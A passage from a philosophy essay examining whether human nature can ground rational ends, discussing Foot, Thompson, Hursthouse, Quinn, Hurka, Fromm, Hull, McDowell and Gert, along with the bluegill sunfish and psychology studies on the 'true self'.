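4. So Maklay's will is defective.

It makes no difference that the photograph would not have harmed the servant, just as it makes no difference that no storm reaches the oak. Foot also doesn't have to show that Maklay would have been worse off, though in 1959 she thought she had to show something like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that she then argued that people need virtues as they need their limbs, because they can achieve little without other people's help. She later decided that being just can sometimes require too great a sacrifice for that argument to work.

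Foot does not hold that people must keep every promise, as Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"* notes. If the servant had fallen ill and a doctor had needed a photograph of his rash, Maklay could have taken one and still given his promise its proper weight.

Unlike a wolf, which can't ask why it should join the hunt, a man can ask why he should keep his word. Foot therefore judges human beings by how they respond to reasons as well as by what they do. This allows her to reject some conclusions that would follow for animals. She counts being unable to have children as a defect in a human body, but she denies that choosing not to have them is a defect in the will, because a person may have good reasons for that choice.

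### Hursthouse's four ends

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gives a more detailed standard in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She thinks we evaluate a plant by how well its parts and operations serve two ends, its own survival and the continuation of its species. For animals that can feel pain, she adds a third end, freedom from pain and the enjoyment characteristic of their kind. For social animals such as wolves, she adds a fourth, the good functioning of the group.

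An animal has to serve each end in the way characteristic of its species. A wolf that survived by stealing from its pack would serve one end, its own survival, at the expense of another, the good of the pack. A bee that dies stinging an intruder is not defective, because the sting protects the hive.

Hursthouse uses the same four ends to test whether a human character trait is a virtue. Honesty counts as a virtue, for instance, if honest people can generally live, bring up children, enjoy themselves and work together better than dishonest ones. She also considers whether complete impartiality could be a virtue, which would mean caring no more for one's own children than for strangers. Impartial people might do a lot of good, but defenders of the trait would have to show that children would still grow up well and communities would hold together without special ties.

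Hursthouse says that human beings characteristically act in ways they can rightly see as good. Unlike wolves, they have no single way of finding food or raising their young. The word "rightly" means that we can't identify the virtues just by listing human habits, because we need some idea of good reasons before we apply the test.

Hursthouse uses her four ends as standards for judging traits. She does not tell each person to pursue all four, and a childless woman is not a worse person for failing to continue the species. Her account therefore makes the virtues, and the concern for others they involve, part of being a good human being, but it does not rank final ends or require everyone to have the same ones.

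### From a defective will to an irrational end

Even if a promise-breaker's will is defective, he might not be irrational. A follower of Hume could agree that Maklay would have been a bad human being if he had broken his promise, but still deny that he would have reasoned badly.

Thompson explains how Foot can connect human nature with rationality. Reasoning about what to do is a capacity, like sight, and what counts as a sound capacity depends on the life form. A human being who can't tell a ripe tomato from a green one may be colour-blind, but a cat that can't has nothing wrong with its eyes. If human beings who reason well take promises into account, a man who ignores his promises has a defect in his practical reason, and Thompson says "irrationality" is the name for such defects. He explains the difference between justice and etiquette in the same way. When we call an act bad manners,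 we may only be appealing to a convention, but when we call it unjust, we mean that the person's will or reasoning has worked badly.

Foot can apply the same reasoning to the man who wants agony for its own sake. Pain leads animals, including human beings, to protect themselves from injury. A human being who sought agony only for its own sake would be failing to respond to a consideration that human beings need to respond to. According to the encyclopedia, Foot had already held in 1959 that no rational person seeks an injury for itself.

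Thompson allows that there might be a species whose members reason only about how to get what they want. Hume would be right about them, and a Humean can claim that human beings are such a species. Foot can answer that people often call choices reasonable or unreasonable without asking what the person wants, but the Humean thinks they are mistaken to do so. Thompson says that nobody can settle the question by observing human beings from outside, as a biologist observes wolves. He thinks people know from within that justice gives them reasons, and he admits that at a certain level their confidence must be "groundless".

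Foot found a further argument in the work of Warren Quinn, the philosopher who imagined the man with the radios. Quinn (1992), in *Rationality and the Human Good*, takes as his target the neo-Humean view that practical reason aims at satisfying a person's desires as fully as possible, once they have been corrected for misinformation and wishful thinking. He asks what would be so important about practical rationality if that were all it did. We can set out the argument like this:

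1. On the neo-Humean view, being practically rational means being good at satisfying one's desires, whatever they are for.
2. So a man with shameful desires may be fully rational in doing shameful things, and irrational if he holds back.
3. But practical rationality is supposed to have a special authority, as the excellence that matters most in deciding how to live.
4. An excellence that served shameful ends as readily as good ones would not deserve this authority.
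5. So the neo-Humean view is not a correct account of practical rationality.

Quinn mentions Foot's example of Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a Nazi death camp, who escaped to Brazil after the war. When the police caught him at 68, he said he had thoroughly enjoyed Brazil and hadn't thought about the past. If his desires were consistent and he satisfied most of them, a neo-Humean has to say he managed his life very rationally. Quinn thinks that if "rational" means this, we should stop treating it as the highest praise for a practical decision.

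Quinn observes that the argument doesn't apply to Hume, who made no claims for practical rationality. Modern Humeans are more vulnerable to it. For instance, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey presents his theory of rational choice as a theory about which option is most desirable, and it is hard to see what could matter more to someone making a choice.

A Humean could also deny that practical rationality has the authority Quinn describes. It might be an ordinary skill, like playing chess, that a wicked man can have. This reply is consistent, but if it is right, it matters much less whether an end is irrational. Calling a man's cruelty rational in this sense means only that it suits his other desires, and we can still ask whether he has good reason to give it up.

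Even for someone who accepts that authority, the argument shows only that practical reason can't be neutral between shameful ends and decent ones. It doesn't establish which ends are shameful, and it doesn't cover harmless ends such as counting blades of grass.

Foot thought natural goodness could help explain what makes an end rational. She had previously assumed that philosophers should first work out what rationality is and then ask whether moral action meets that standard. After considering Quinn's question, she reversed the order and made goodness of the will a condition of practical rationality. Morality is not the only source of reasons in her account, since a person's own good and many of their desires also provide them. To reason well, a person has to weigh these together with their promises and other people's needs.

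On Foot's account, some ends are irrational, including cruelty for its own sake. Some concerns are required, since a person who gives no weight to justice, or to her own future, reasons badly no matter what she wants. Within those limits, Foot leaves most final ends optional. A woman can be equally rational whether she devotes herself to music, farming or her grandchildren, and Foot does not say which is best. Critics doubt that biology supports this standard, or that the standard gives a man like Wagner any reason to care.

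### Perfecting human nature

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka does rank ends. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he defends the view that a good human life develops the properties that make up human nature. His argument has four steps:

1. Human nature consists of the properties that are essential to human beings and that they have only because they are living things.
2. It is good to develop these properties to a high degree.
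3. They include having a certain kind of body and being able to form and act on complex beliefs and intentions.
4. So physical excellence, knowledge and practical achievement are good in themselves.

Hurka calls a property "essential" if a human being could not exist without it. Being essential is not enough to make a property worth developing, because every human being necessarily takes up space, and so does a stone. Hurka also does not follow Aristotle in looking for properties peculiar to human beings. There are many of these, such as making fires and killing for fun, and he sees no reason to think them worth developing.

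Hurka measures how far people have developed these properties. A general principle that explains many facts is worth more than an isolated fact, and a complex project that combines many smaller aims is worth more than a simple one. The man who counts blades of grass therefore does badly with his favourite activity, which gives him a long series of unrelated numbers. He does better when he solves mathematical problems, even though he does that only for the fee. His enjoyment of counting, which decided the matter for Rawls, doesn't make the activity any better on Hurka's theory.

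Since excellence comes in degrees, Hurka's account of the good ranks ends without requiring anyone to pursue a particular one. He adds a separate, demanding moral principle that people should bring about as much excellence as they can, in everyone's lives and not just their own. A person who violates this principle acts wrongly, but not necessarily irrationally.

Perfectionism explains surprisingly little about why pain is bad. Agony usually makes knowledge and achievement harder, but it is not their opposite. If a man wanted an hour of agony that left his body and mind as capable as before, a perfectionist could at most object that he had wasted an hour. Anyone who thinks agony is bad in itself has to add that claim to the theory.

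### True needs and needs that a society produces

The German-American psychoanalyst Erich Fromm approached the question through what people need. In *The Sane Society* (1955), he argued that a whole society can make its members want things that are bad for them. If everyone around a man shares his unhealthy wants, he will feel normal. Fromm called this a "socially patterned defect". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

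1. Human beings are animals, but unlike other animals they are aware of themselves, of being separate from others, and of their coming death.
2. This gives them needs besides food, sleep and sex. They need to be close to other people, to create or affect something, to feel rooted somewhere, to have a sense of who they are, and to have a picture of the world that gives them something to live for.
3. They can meet each need in ways that help them develop or in ways that stunt them.
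4. A society can teach people to prefer the stunting ways and to want things that meet none of these needs.
5. So the fact that people want something strongly, or that nearly everyone wants it, does not show that they truly need it.

A man can meet his need to be close to others by loving someone, submitting to a leader, or dominating his family. All of these relieve his loneliness, but Fromm thinks only love lets him remain an independent person. A woman might work long hours to replace a car that runs well, because her neighbours have replaced theirs. She feels she needs the new car, but Fromm would say she needs a sense of who she is, and that advertisers have taught her to look for it in buying a car.

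Much of this is criticism of means, which a follower of Hume can accept. If the woman wants the car only to feel that she is somebody, and it won't have that effect for long, she has chosen badly by her own standards. But even if she has come to want new cars for their own sake and is content, Fromm would say that she has a defect, because she has failed to develop capacities that human beings have. Since she has no symptoms or regrets, he must rely on a view about what counts as healthy development to distinguish a true need from a produced one in her case.

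Fromm thinks that nobody can escape the needs he describes, and that people who meet none of them go mad. Among the ways of meeting them, he ranks love above domination and creating above destroying. In *Man for Himself* (1947), he compares ethics to applied sciences such as engineering and medicine, whose rules bind only people who want the result. He says we can imagine a society that doesn't want bridges, but not one whose members don't want to live, and he treats a wish to die as a sign of illness. Whether people are rationally required to choose the better ways therefore depends on a desire to live, which he thinks every healthy person has. The requirement would bind the depressed man who wanted to die only if Fromm could also show that the man ought to want to live.

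## Can a true human nature be identified, and does it give anyone a reason?

Fromm thinks that a contented woman who wants new cars for their own sake has failed to develop as human beings should. To defend this, he has to say what proper human development is and how he knows. He also has to explain why she has a reason to change if she doesn't care about developing that way. Anyone who derives rational ends from human nature faces both problems, and solving the first doesn't solve the second, just as a vet can describe a healthy tapeworm without giving anyone a reason to help tapeworms flourish.

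According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, philosophers disagree most starkly over whether the expression "human nature" refers to anything at all. Some who deny that it does base their arguments on the relation between nature and culture, and others base theirs on evolution.

### Hull on evolved species

The American philosopher of biology David Hull gave the best-known argument from evolution in *On Human Nature* (1986). It runs roughly as follows:

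1. Species evolve, largely through natural selection.
2. Natural selection needs variation, because it can't favour one trait over another unless individuals differ.
3. So all species vary, including the human species.
4. So it is very unlikely that any set of invariable traits characterises human beings.
5. If everyone now alive does share some set of traits, that is largely an evolutionary accident.
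6. So anyone who bases ethics on human nature is basing it on "historical happenstance".

Many biologists say that descent, rather than shared traits, makes an animal a member of its species. New Humanist compares belonging to a species with belonging to the Royal Family, which depends on who a person's parents are, not on what the person is like. On this view, a calf born with two heads is still a cow, and a creature from another planet would not be human, however closely it resembled us.

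Hull's argument is strong against the claim that all human beings must share certain traits. It is weaker if "human nature" means only the traits that most people have because of how the species evolved, such as walking upright and learning a language, because evolution is compatible with many such traits. But these traits don't provide a standard for judging ends, because most people probably also have some tendency to favour their own group and to resent rivals.

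An accident of evolution can still settle what is good for a creature, so the point about accidents is less damaging than it sounds. The distant ancestors of human beings lost the ability to make vitamin C through such an accident. As a result, sailors who went without fresh food for months got scurvy, and they had good reason to eat lemons. But the sailors also wanted to be well, and a follower of Hume can explain their reason by that desire.

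It is harder to accept that an accident could settle which ends are worth having. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Foot can reply that these would be different creatures, with a different way of life and different reasons. Her reply is consistent, but it means that people's reasons not to kill their brothers depend partly on how human beings happen to live.

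### Thompson's reply and the sunfish

Thompson can accept all the biology in Hull's argument, because "the wolf has four legs" is neither a statistic nor a claim about how wolves evolved. William Harvey could explain how the heart circulates the blood in 1628 without knowing how organs evolve, which Darwin explained more than two centuries later. If Thompson is right about what these judgments mean, people can describe the human life form without claiming that every human being fits the description or that humans will always live as they do now.

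This is a good answer to Hull, but Thompson's view has more trouble with species in which cooperators and cheats are both normal. The bluegill sunfish, a North American freshwater fish, has two sorts of male. One grows large, digs nests, courts females and guards the eggs. The other matures young, stays small, and darts into another male's nest while he is spawning to fertilise some of the eggs. These smaller males never guard a nest, and they depend on the males they cheat.

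A simple calculation shows how both sorts can persist. Let *s* be the proportion of males that sneak, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

- a nesting male leaves 10 − 6*s* offspring on average, because more sneakers steal more of his matings;
- a sneaker leaves 12 − 12*s*, because more sneakers compete for fewer nests.

When sneakers are very rare, each leaves about 12 offspring and each nesting male about 10, so sneaking spreads. When half the males sneak, a sneaker leaves 6 and a nesting male 7, so sneaking declines. The two do equally well when a third of the males sneak, at 8 offspring each, and natural selection keeps the population near that point.

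By Thompson's rule, if the male bluegill guards a nest, a male that doesn't is defective. But a sneaker doesn't seem defective, because his sneaking plays a part in his reproduction, which is the test Foot applies to the peacock's tail. Thompson could say that the bluegill has two kinds of male, as the honeybee has queens, workers and drones. A sneaker too slow to reach a nest would then be a defective sneaker, but sneaking itself would not be a defect.

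That is a sensible description of bluegills, but it causes difficulty for Foot's argument about promises. She argues that because human beings depend on promises, a person who doesn't treat a promise as a reason has a defective will. Bluegills depend on guarded nests, yet some sound males don't guard one. A species can therefore depend on a behaviour that some of its sound members lack. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou pressed this objection in "Getting on in a Varied World" (2006). The objection doesn't require proof that human cheats are a distinct natural type, because Foot has to rule that possibility out. Some researchers have suggested that psychopathy persists because it is advantageous when rare, though others dispute this.

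Foot can answer that a human life goes well or badly in more ways than a fish's does, so a cheat with many children can still be defective as a human being. This seems right, but she then needs an account of a good human life that explains why a cheat falls short, and biologists can't supply one by counting offspring.

Thompson would say that we know our own life form from within. In his story about the jellyfish, the biologist corrects her mistake by finding more jellyfish. But if one anthropologist says that the human being keeps promises, and another says that human beings include both keepers and breakers of promises, meeting more people won't settle their disagreement, because both expect to meet some of each. Thompson doesn't rest his claims about human beings on biological evidence, which protects them from biological objections but also means that biology can't support them. A claim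 about the human will therefore has much less support than a claim about an oak's roots.

### Cruelty is natural too

The same difficulty arises whenever someone picks out part of what people do as their "true" nature. People in every society comfort frightened children and share food. They also humiliate rivals and enjoy revenge. To say that kindness belongs to true human nature and cruelty corrupts it, we need a way to decide which behavior belongs to that nature and which doesn't.

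Any test we use to decide what belongs to human nature may let in cruelty or aggression. Cruelty is widespread, and toddlers bite and grab without being taught, just as they hand a stranger something he has dropped. If we count what only human beings do, we have to include killing for fun, an example Hurka himself mentions. Counting traits that help a group survive looks more promising, but cruelty to outsiders may sometimes help a group survive, and we would still have to explain why the group's survival matters more than the pleasures of the cruel.

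To identify human nature, Fromm would look at how people develop in a healthy society. He would presumably not call a society healthy if it produced contented bullies, however stable it was, so he has already judged that bullying is bad. Aquinas and Hursthouse also rely on a prior value judgment. Aquinas does so when he holds that reason approves some inclinations and not others, and Hursthouse does so when she asks what people can *rightly* see as good.

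Hurka hoped to avoid the problem by limiting human nature to essential properties. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in "Essence and Perfection" (1999) that this doesn't work. If human nature is to explain why some activities are good, Hurka must identify it without first deciding what is good. The properties he identifies must also turn out to be worth developing. Kitcher doubts that any account of the human essence can meet both conditions.

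A biologist might define human nature by descent from human parents or by certain features of human chromosomes, but nobody thinks it is good to develop these to a high degree. Forming complex beliefs and intentions is much more worthwhile, but a child with a severe brain disorder may never be able to do it, and she is still human. If Hurka leaves out the chromosomes and keeps the complex beliefs because the beliefs are valuable, he is using a judgment of value to decide what human nature is. He could drop the claim about essences and simply hold that knowledge and achievement are good. That view is plausible, but like Finnis's, it doesn't derive what is good from human nature.

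Some philosophers accept the circle but deny that it does any harm. They compare inquiry to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but must stand on others while they do it. Someone might begin with the ideal of caring equally for every child in the world, then give it up on learning how badly children develop when no particular adult is devoted to them. Facts about human beings have corrected this person's value judgment, but with the help of another value judgment, that it matters how children develop. Someone who doesn't care how children develop can learn the same facts without revising any of their values. So this method can improve the views of people who already share some values, but it doesn't provide a standard independent of those values.

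### Experiments on the "true self"

Psychologists have studied how people make a similar choice about individuals. When a drinker reforms, his friends may say he has become his real self, but they seldom say this when he relapses. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people identify a person's "true self" with whatever they themselves consider good.

In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behavior had changed. In one description, a man who had mistreated ethnic minorities began to treat them with respect. Other participants read about the opposite change. Each participant saw four changes for the better, four for the worse, and four that were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. For each change, participants said whether it came from the person's true self (the deepest and most essential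 part of him), his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people), or "none of the above". They attributed more of the good changes than the bad ones to the true self.

The second study, with 201 people, used changes that divide Americans politically, such as going from atheism to religion or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Liberals and conservatives were each more inclined to see the true self emerging in changes towards their own side's values.

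In their third study, Newman and colleagues found that the preference for good behaviour did not depend on whether beliefs or feelings had caused it. This counts against a simpler explanation of these results, that people identify the true self with either considered beliefs or feelings, and good conduct happened to come from the source they favoured. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes a man who thinks homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals tended to attribute his desire to his true self, while conservatives tended to attribute his belief to it.

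In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) independently repeated the first two studies with a much larger sample of 803 Americans. They published their plan before collecting data. Participants rated how true to himself a person was being after a change, using a nine-point scale. The ratings averaged 6.81 after changes for the better, 5.74 after neutral changes and 5.23 after changes for the worse.

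The political result was clear as well. The participants rated how far each change came from the person's true self, again on a nine-point scale:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect sizes, on a standard measure from 0 to 1, differed from the original ones. For the choice between the true and surface selves, the effect of whether a change was good, bad or neutral fell from 0.39 to 0.20. The political effect rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Both patterns look real, but the small original samples gave a poor estimate of their strength.

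The pattern varied across the stories. In the one about alcoholism, 65 per cent of participants attributed a change for the better to the true self, and only 35 per cent attributed a change for the worse to it. In a story about a boss, 44 per cent attributed the change for the better to the true self and 59 per cent the change for the worse, although the nine-point ratings still slightly favoured the improved boss. Participants also didn't regard bad changes as merely superficial. When Lee and Feldman asked them to rate separately, from 0 to 100, how far bad changes reflected each self, the true self averaged 54.9 and the surface self 47.6.

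Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, an editor's assessment of the replication, notes that people also overrate their own abilities and achievements. But ordinary vanity does not seem to explain the replicated result, because the participants were judging strangers, who were supposed to be unlike them.

The belief that the true self is good also doesn't seem to depend on a cheerful view of people. De Freitas and colleagues measured misanthropy in 280 Americans with a questionnaire. Participants' scores predicted whether they expected a character in a story to return to his old behaviour, yet even misanthropes tended to see the true self as good. The researchers then compared the United States with Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to think of the self as more bound up with others, and found effects of similar size in all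 four countries.

In a related study, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) reported that people think someone's identity depends more on her moral traits than on her memory, perception or preferences. Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

Some newer results complicate this. *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four preregistered studies with 2,911 participants, which suggest that people do not always think a life of moral excellence brings someone closest to her true self. After all, morality also constrains what people do. These findings don't contradict the earlier experiments, because a woman might feel most herself when playing the violin and still think that her cruel streak is not part of who she really is.

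In a journal-club discussion published by Cognition and Culture, a contributor notes that Strohminger calls the true self a folk concept and "a hopeful phantasm". The experiments show that people with different values find different true selves in the same person, as we would expect if they were consulting their values and not discovering a fact about him. This doesn't prove that the true self is a phantasm. Some of them may have the right values and so identify his true self correctly, but the experiments give us no way to tell who they are.

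### From one person to a species

A claim about someone's true self is about what that person is like deep down, while a claim about human nature is about what human beings are like as a kind. Someone's true self could include something peculiar to her, such as a lifelong passion for moths. A mother may believe that her son is truly gentle without having any opinion about human beings in general. And if Gustav Wagner was cruel deep down, a follower of Foot could say that he was true to himself but defective as a human being.

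None of these experiments asked participants what human nature is. The nearest evidence comes from Lee and Feldman, whose participants rated the average person's true self at 71.8 out of 100 for moral goodness and 27.2 for badness. De Freitas and colleagues also mention an experiment about an imaginary nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others. People tended to think that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. They may well read their values into the human species too.

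Even a direct test would not refute Foot or Aquinas, because they offer arguments, not just impressions, but it would give their readers a reason for caution. A liberal and a conservative who each find that human nature supports their own political views should both wonder whether they chose the evidence to fit those views.

### The wolf that asks why

Suppose now that someone has found the right standard, and that by this standard human beings cooperate and keep their promises. John McDowell, in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), argued that this still wouldn't give anyone a reason to do so. He was criticising the position that Foot later set out in *Natural Goodness*, and he made his point with a wolf that acquires the power of reason:

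1. Wolves need to hunt together.
2. An ordinary wolf simply joins the hunt, but a wolf with reason can think of alternatives, such as lying in the shade and eating what the others kill.
3. So it can ask why it should join in.
4. "Wolves need to hunt together" and "I am a wolf" do not imply "I need to hunt." In the same way, "human beings have thirty-two teeth" does not imply that any particular person has thirty-two.
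5. So the fact about wolves doesn't by itself give this wolf a reason to hunt.

The fourth step relies on the same feature that protected Thompson's view from Hull's argument, which is that judgments about a life form can be true even when many individuals don't fit them. Such judgments therefore don't establish what is true of any particular individual, including what it needs.

The wolf may have other reasons to join the hunt. It might enjoy the chase, or the pack might drive it away if it doesn't take part. These reasons depend on its desires, so a follower of Hume can accept them. The wolf therefore tests Foot's view only if it can idle safely and has no wish to hunt. Telling such a wolf that idling makes it defective won't help, because it can reply that being defective doesn't seem to stop a wolf from eating well.

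McDowell himself does not conclude that all reasons depend on desires. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a "second nature", a trained ability to notice reasons. A girl who has learned to be a good friend sees that her friend's trouble is a reason to help. She doesn't infer this from facts about what the human species needs, and she may not be able to prove it to someone with a different upbringing. When she examines her outlook critically, she relies on other parts of it. McDowell therefore thinks there are reasons to be kind and just, but that biology doesn't prove them.

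### Can Foot answer the wolf?

Foot can reply that the wolf's question already assumes a standard. Quinn distinguishes *reason*, the faculty people use to work out what to do, from *rationality*, the excellence of that faculty. McDowell's wolf has reason but may use it badly. On Foot's view, whether it reasons well depends on its life form. Rational animals that lived by hunting together would presumably reason well only if they treated "the others are relying on me" as a reason. A wolf that didn't would have defective practical reason, just as a wolf that couldn't smell a deer would have a defective nose.

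If the wolf then asks why it should reason well, it is asking for a reason to do what it has reason to do. Gert thought nobody could sensibly ask "Why do what is rationally required?", and Foot can say the same about the wolf's question.

Foot doesn't derive our duties from a duty to be a good human being, though critics often suppose that she does and ask why anyone should care about being a non-defective member of a species. Maklay's reason for not taking the photograph was that he had promised, not that taking it would have made him a defective human being. Facts about human life explain why a promise counts as a reason, and a man can respond to that reason without ever thinking about those facts. So when the wolf says that it doesn't care about being a good wolf, it is rejecting a reason that Foot never offered.

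But the wolf can refine its question and ask whether the others' reliance on it is really a reason. A second wolf could offer a rival theory that a wolf reasons well when it gets the most meat for the least effort. Both theories fit a pack in which most wolves hunt and a few idle. Foot has to explain why her theory, rather than the rival, describes sound reasoning for wolves.

She can't say that most wolves reason her way, because Thompson insists that what most members do doesn't define a life form. She could say that packs need wolves who reason her way, but the sunfish show that a group can need cooperators without every sound member being one. She could also say that the others' reliance is itself a good reason. She may be right, but then she could have told the wolf so at the beginning, without appealing to its life form.

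The comparison with the senses hides this gap. A colour-blind man can discover his defect by his own standards, because he dislikes sour tomatoes and keeps picking green ones where his friends pick ripe ones. The idle wolf gets everything it wants, so it has no similar way of finding out that it reasons badly.

So Foot's reply assumes the point in dispute. If her standard of practical reason is correct, the reply explains what is wrong with the idle wolf, but it doesn't show the wolf that the standard is correct. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hoped to prove to a man like Wagner, from neutral premises, that he had reason to live differently.

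The wolf's question is no evidence that the neo-Humean standard is the true one, however, because Foot is right that nobody can demand a reason without accepting some standard for what counts as one. The wolf could just as well ask why it should take the means to its own ends, and a neo-Humean who answers that this is what reasoning well *is* has also assumed a standard that the wolf rejects. Finlay avoids this difficulty only by denying that there are any rational norms that people can break.

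These problems affect some ends less than others. Descriptions of human nature differ over whether people are basically loyal or selfish, but on all of them a sound human being treats her own pain as something to avoid. The few children born unable to feel pain show why, since they bite their tongues badly and walk on broken bones. A man who sought agony for its own sake would conflict with every plausible account of how human beings reason, so in his case it hardly matters which account we choose.

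He could still repeat the wolf's question and ask why he should reason as human beings do. But most people are more certain that agony is worth avoiding than they are of any theory of life forms. A person in agony knows that the agony gives her a reason to make it stop, without first learning how her species lives.

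## Where do the two accounts disagree, and do they apply to agents that are not human?

Gert and Foot can both call it irrational to seek agony for its own sake, but Gert relies on what people avoid and Foot on what sound human reasoning requires. They therefore disagree about some other ends, and their accounts apply to different kinds of agent.

### Five ends compared

In the table, "stated" means Culver, Gert or Foot gave the verdict for this case or a very similar one. "Inferred" means the verdict seems to follow from other things they wrote.

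| End | Culver and Gert | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Dying for no reason | Irrational (stated) | Irrational (inferred) |
| A life of trivial counting | Allowed if it does the counter no harm (inferred) | A poor human life, but perhaps not irrational (inferred) |
| Choosing not to have children | Allowed, even without a reason (inferred) | Allowed where there are good reasons (stated) |
| Cruelty that costs the cruel person nothing | Allowed, though immoral (stated) | Irrational (inferred) |
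| Dying to save strangers | Allowed but not required (stated) | Allowed (inferred) |

The verdict on counting is the hardest of Foot's to infer. In *Natural Goodness* she recalls a doctor who described a patient, perhaps after a lobotomy, as perfectly happy all day picking up leaves. She observes that even the kindest father would not arrange such an operation for a normal child. Gert would agree about the operation, since it disables the child, but he would not object to a man with his mind intact picking up leaves because he enjoys it. Foot can say that this man is missing much of what is good in a human life, but she also allows that a person's own desires can give him reasons, so it is not clear that she would call him irrational.

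Gert is more permissive than Foot about the choice not to have children, but stricter about one way of carrying it out. A woman who never has children suffers none of the harms on his list, so she needs no reason. A man who has a vasectomy gives up an ability, so he does need a reason, although wanting to avoid an unplanned pregnancy would surely be adequate. Foot defends the choice, but her defence leaves open how she would judge someone who made it without a good reason.

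Both accounts allow a person to die for strangers. Foot does not think a farm boy from the Sudetenland acted irrationally when he refused to join the SS and was executed by the Nazis. But Gert's reason for allowing self-sacrifice also covers much worse acts. *Ethics*, a Wordtrade page that summarises Gert's 1998 book from his own précis, explains that it can be rationally allowed to act immorally and against one's own interest to benefit a group one cares about. A man who blows himself up in a crowded market might therefore act rationally if he believes that his nation will gain enough from it. Gert would call him immoral, while Foot would also call him irrational. Gert was aware of such people. According to McMaster University's notes, he thought that racism, nationalism and religion lead to far more harm than self-interest does.

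### A few prohibitions or a standard for a whole life

Gert and Foot largely agree about what is immoral. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, Gert names Foot among the philosophers who think that all rational people would put forward a moral code that prohibits killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises. He adds that everyone in the natural law tradition holds that acting morally is never irrational, but only some hold that acting immorally is irrational. Gert accepts only the first claim, while Foot accepts both.

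Gert and Foot disagree because they use the word "rational" for different purposes. Gert uses "irrational" only to rule out a few actions, so he can't use rationality to rank the rest or to say how a person should live. Foot asks whether a person's will as a whole is in good order. A man can pass Gert's test just by not hurting himself, however little he cares about anyone else, but that is not enough to pass Foot's.

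Gert argues against such a demanding standard. He holds that an account of rationality fails if it would ever let a moral agent advise someone she cares about to act irrationally. Suppose a friend had told Maklay to break his promise and photograph his sleeping servant, since the servant would never know. If breaking the promise would have been irrational, as Foot thinks, then the friend was urging someone he cared about to act irrationally, and Gert would conclude that Foot's account fails.

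Foot can answer that the friend gave bad advice, since affection doesn't make anyone a good judge of reasons. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Gert's test is bad. He reserves "irrational" for criticism that nobody could sensibly dismiss, and Maklay could easily have dismissed the criticism that he had treated a promise too lightly. So the dispute is partly about the word "irrational" and partly about whether a promise gives a man enough reason to keep it when he would lose nothing by breaking it. Joshua Gert thinks his distinction between requiring and justifying also explains why some reasons seem to affect whether an action is rational only if the agent cares about them, and a promise may be one of these reasons.

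### Does Gert's list rest on human nature?

Bernard Gert linked his list to human nature in the title of a 1990 article, "Rationality, Human Nature, and Lists". PhilArchive's *Citations of Rationality, human nature, and lists* records six later works that cite it, but most are about other subjects, such as moral motivation. Gert placed his theory in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who based natural law on what people need to live in peace, without relying on theology. In 2001–02, according to the National Humanities Center's *Bernard Gert, 2001–2002*, he was writing a chapter on pleasure and pain for a book about human nature.

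Gert used a list because he thought no formula could replace it. If "rational" meant "satisfying as many of one's desires as possible", a man who wanted only to die would be rational to starve himself. Gert also pointed to how children learn the word. Adults tell a child not to do something because she will burn herself or break a toy she loves, and only later explain that a good enough reason can make such an action sensible. She learns which things count as harms while she learns to avoid them.

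This explains why Gert wanted a list but not why it has these five items. He defined a harm as something that all rational persons avoid unless they have a reason not to. Imagine a species of animals that can reason but, like Pacific salmon, breed once and die soon afterwards. Once they have bred, they lose all interest in living and let predators eat them for no further reason. If they are rational, then not all rational persons avoid death, and death does not belong on the list, even for human beings. If they are irrational, Gert has to show this without relying on what rational persons avoid. He could instead restrict the definition to rational *human beings*, but the list would then depend on what human beings are like.

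Disability depends on human nature more directly. A goose that cannot fly is disabled, but a woman who cannot fly is not. To explain the difference, we have to say how women and geese live, and Thompson calls statements of this sort natural historical judgments. Gert could avoid relying on them by counting as a disability only the loss of an ability that a person already has. But suppose a man who has been blind from birth refuses a safe and painless cure for no reason. On this view, he would be passing up a good rather than accepting a harm, so his refusal would be rational, which is hard to believe.

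Still, Gert needs to know much less about human nature than Foot does. He needs to know that human beings can die, feel pain and lose their abilities, and that nearly all of them avoid these things when they see no point in them. He can establish this without deciding whether kindness or cruelty belongs to "true" human nature. He also does not infer that pain is bad from its role in human life.

His case for morality also uses facts about human vulnerability. McMaster's notes set out an argument that it is irrational not to endorse morality in public, provided that people reason only from beliefs that all moral agents share:

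1. Any moral agent can harm any other, nobody wants to suffer harm, and everyone makes mistakes.
2. Morality protects moral agents from harm.
3. So other people will see anyone who refuses to endorse it as a danger.
4. Her refusal therefore makes it more likely that they will harm her.
5. The shared beliefs give her no adequate reason to run this risk.
6. So it is irrational for her not to endorse morality publicly.

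The conclusion is about endorsing morality, not obeying it, so a thief who publicly condemns theft fully meets the argument's requirements.

### Beings that cannot suffer and beings that are not human

Three of Gert's harms (death, disability and loss of freedom) seem to apply even to a rational being that feels neither pleasure nor pain, so he could call it irrational for such a being to destroy itself for no reason. This is more plausible if the being has projects. If it is halfway through mapping the stars and wants to finish, it would lose something by dying, but a follower of Hume could explain that loss by its desire to finish. If it has no projects, it is hard to see what it would lose.

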